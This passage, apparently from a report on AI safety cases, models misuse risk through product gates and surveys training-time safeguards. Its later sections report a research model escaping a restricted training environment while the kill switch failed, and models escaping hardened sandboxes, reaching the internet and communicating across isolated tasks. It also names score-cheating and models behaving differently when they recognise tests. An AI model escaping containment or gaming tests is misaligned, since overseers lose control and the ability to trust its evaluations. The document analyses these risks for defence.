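Clymer and colleagues studied the same problem with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly fail. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices in the middle of a project still needed time to finish. Their hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month, so it would have acted in time. They call the one-month period arbitrary, and it would be too long for a harm that takes only a few days or a few requests. They leave fast harms as an open problem. Some cyberattacks may be among them, which would make a gate harder to rely on for hacking than for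 biology.

### Events that should reopen the case

A safeguards case describes one gate, one set of customers and one estimate of who holds the weights. When any of these changes, the developer has to redo the argument. The table shows the effect of some typical changes to the invented app, made one at a time, with s and the limit both held at 0.01.

| Event | What changes in the sum | New R |
|---|---|---|
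| None | – | 0.0045 |
| The developer loosens the gate to spare legitimate users | b rises to 0.05 | 0.0105 |
| A new exemption lets some customers skip the gate | One of the 20 attempts comes from an exempt account, with b = 1 | 0.0143 |
| A fine-tuning service opens | Two of the 20 attempts use it, with b = 0.5 | 0.0141 |
| Someone publishes a bypass, which stays open for a month | b = 1 for that month | 0.0208 |
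| A thief takes the weights | One attempt in the year uses the stolen copy | 0.0140 |
| The developer publishes the weights | b = 1 for everyone | 0.2005 |

Each of these events takes the app over the limit. The exemption is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because the gate still works as well as before for everyone else. One malicious project through an exempt account adds more risk than the other 19 combined.

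Other events raise s. A new version of the model may give better help, or the developer may connect the model to laboratory equipment. The case also needs review if its evidence turns out to be unsound, for example because the red team attacked a different configuration from the one customers use.

A competitor's release can lower R, because s includes only the harm that this model adds to what people could already do. The developer should therefore also report the total risk.

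Goemans and colleagues ask for two documents before release: a revision protocol for updating the safety case when circumstances change, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly. They list the weakness of the emergency protocol as a defeater, since companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release and look for bypasses where real attackers would, including on black markets. This catches new attacks on the gate, but it wouldn't catch a theft or a sales team that grants an exemption. The company needs to assign someone inside it to report those to whoever maintains the case.

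### Before there is a product gate

Some abilities are dangerous during training, when the model has no users and no app to put a gate around. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On September 20, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, and according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed.

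Eight days later the company published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the documentation should cover:

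- On alignment training, developers should find and repair flawed exercises that let a model earn a high score by cheating, and track whether it changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- On containment, they should protect both the sandbox and the infrastructure around it with several layers of security, keep attacking those defences to find holes, and store tamper-proof records of what the models did.
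- On monitoring, they should catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably and set a deadline for answering urgent alerts. If nobody answers in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

Someone other than the authors then writes a "dissent report" that looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the claims. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. After a serious incident, it should publish its findings and notify any affected outsiders.

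IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models. Otherwise, a problem in one model could pass into its successors.

The dissent report serves much the same purpose as the defeaters in the template by Goemans and colleagues, with the advantage that someone is assigned to find them. The automatic pause partly answers the worry about commercial pressure, because nobody has to decide to stop. After the failure on September 20, though, a developer would have to test the pause mechanism regularly before a safety case could rely on it. The guidelines are also still provisional, since OpenAI was putting them into practice in September while working on a framework to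 codify them. In addition, the people with vetoes all work for the company that wants the run to continue.

During training, the model itself takes the place of the malicious user, and containment takes the place of the gate. The model can make a very large number of attempts to escape. Suppose a run has a million episodes, the model tries to leave its sandbox in one of every 100,000, and containment fails in 2% of those attempts. The developer should then expect 10 attempts and 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 escapes per run. A rate of misbehaviour that would look negligible in a test of a few hundred episodes can therefore matter a great deal over a full training run.

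An inability argument is hard to make during training because the model's hacking ability is still growing. A low hacking score from the start of the run will soon be out of date, so the developer has to keep testing new snapshots without product filters and decide beforehand which score would stop the run. A refusal to help with hacking also offers little reassurance at this stage. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

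OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its new containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI could then repair these faults before it resumed frontier training. A case for containment needs evidence from tests like these.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, assigns different safeguards to each stage of a model's development and release. Sandboxes contain the model during research. When staff begin to use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. At public release, the company adds protections against large-scale misuse. A developer that follows this order needs the ungated score well before it has a gate to test, because the strength of the sandbox depends on that score.
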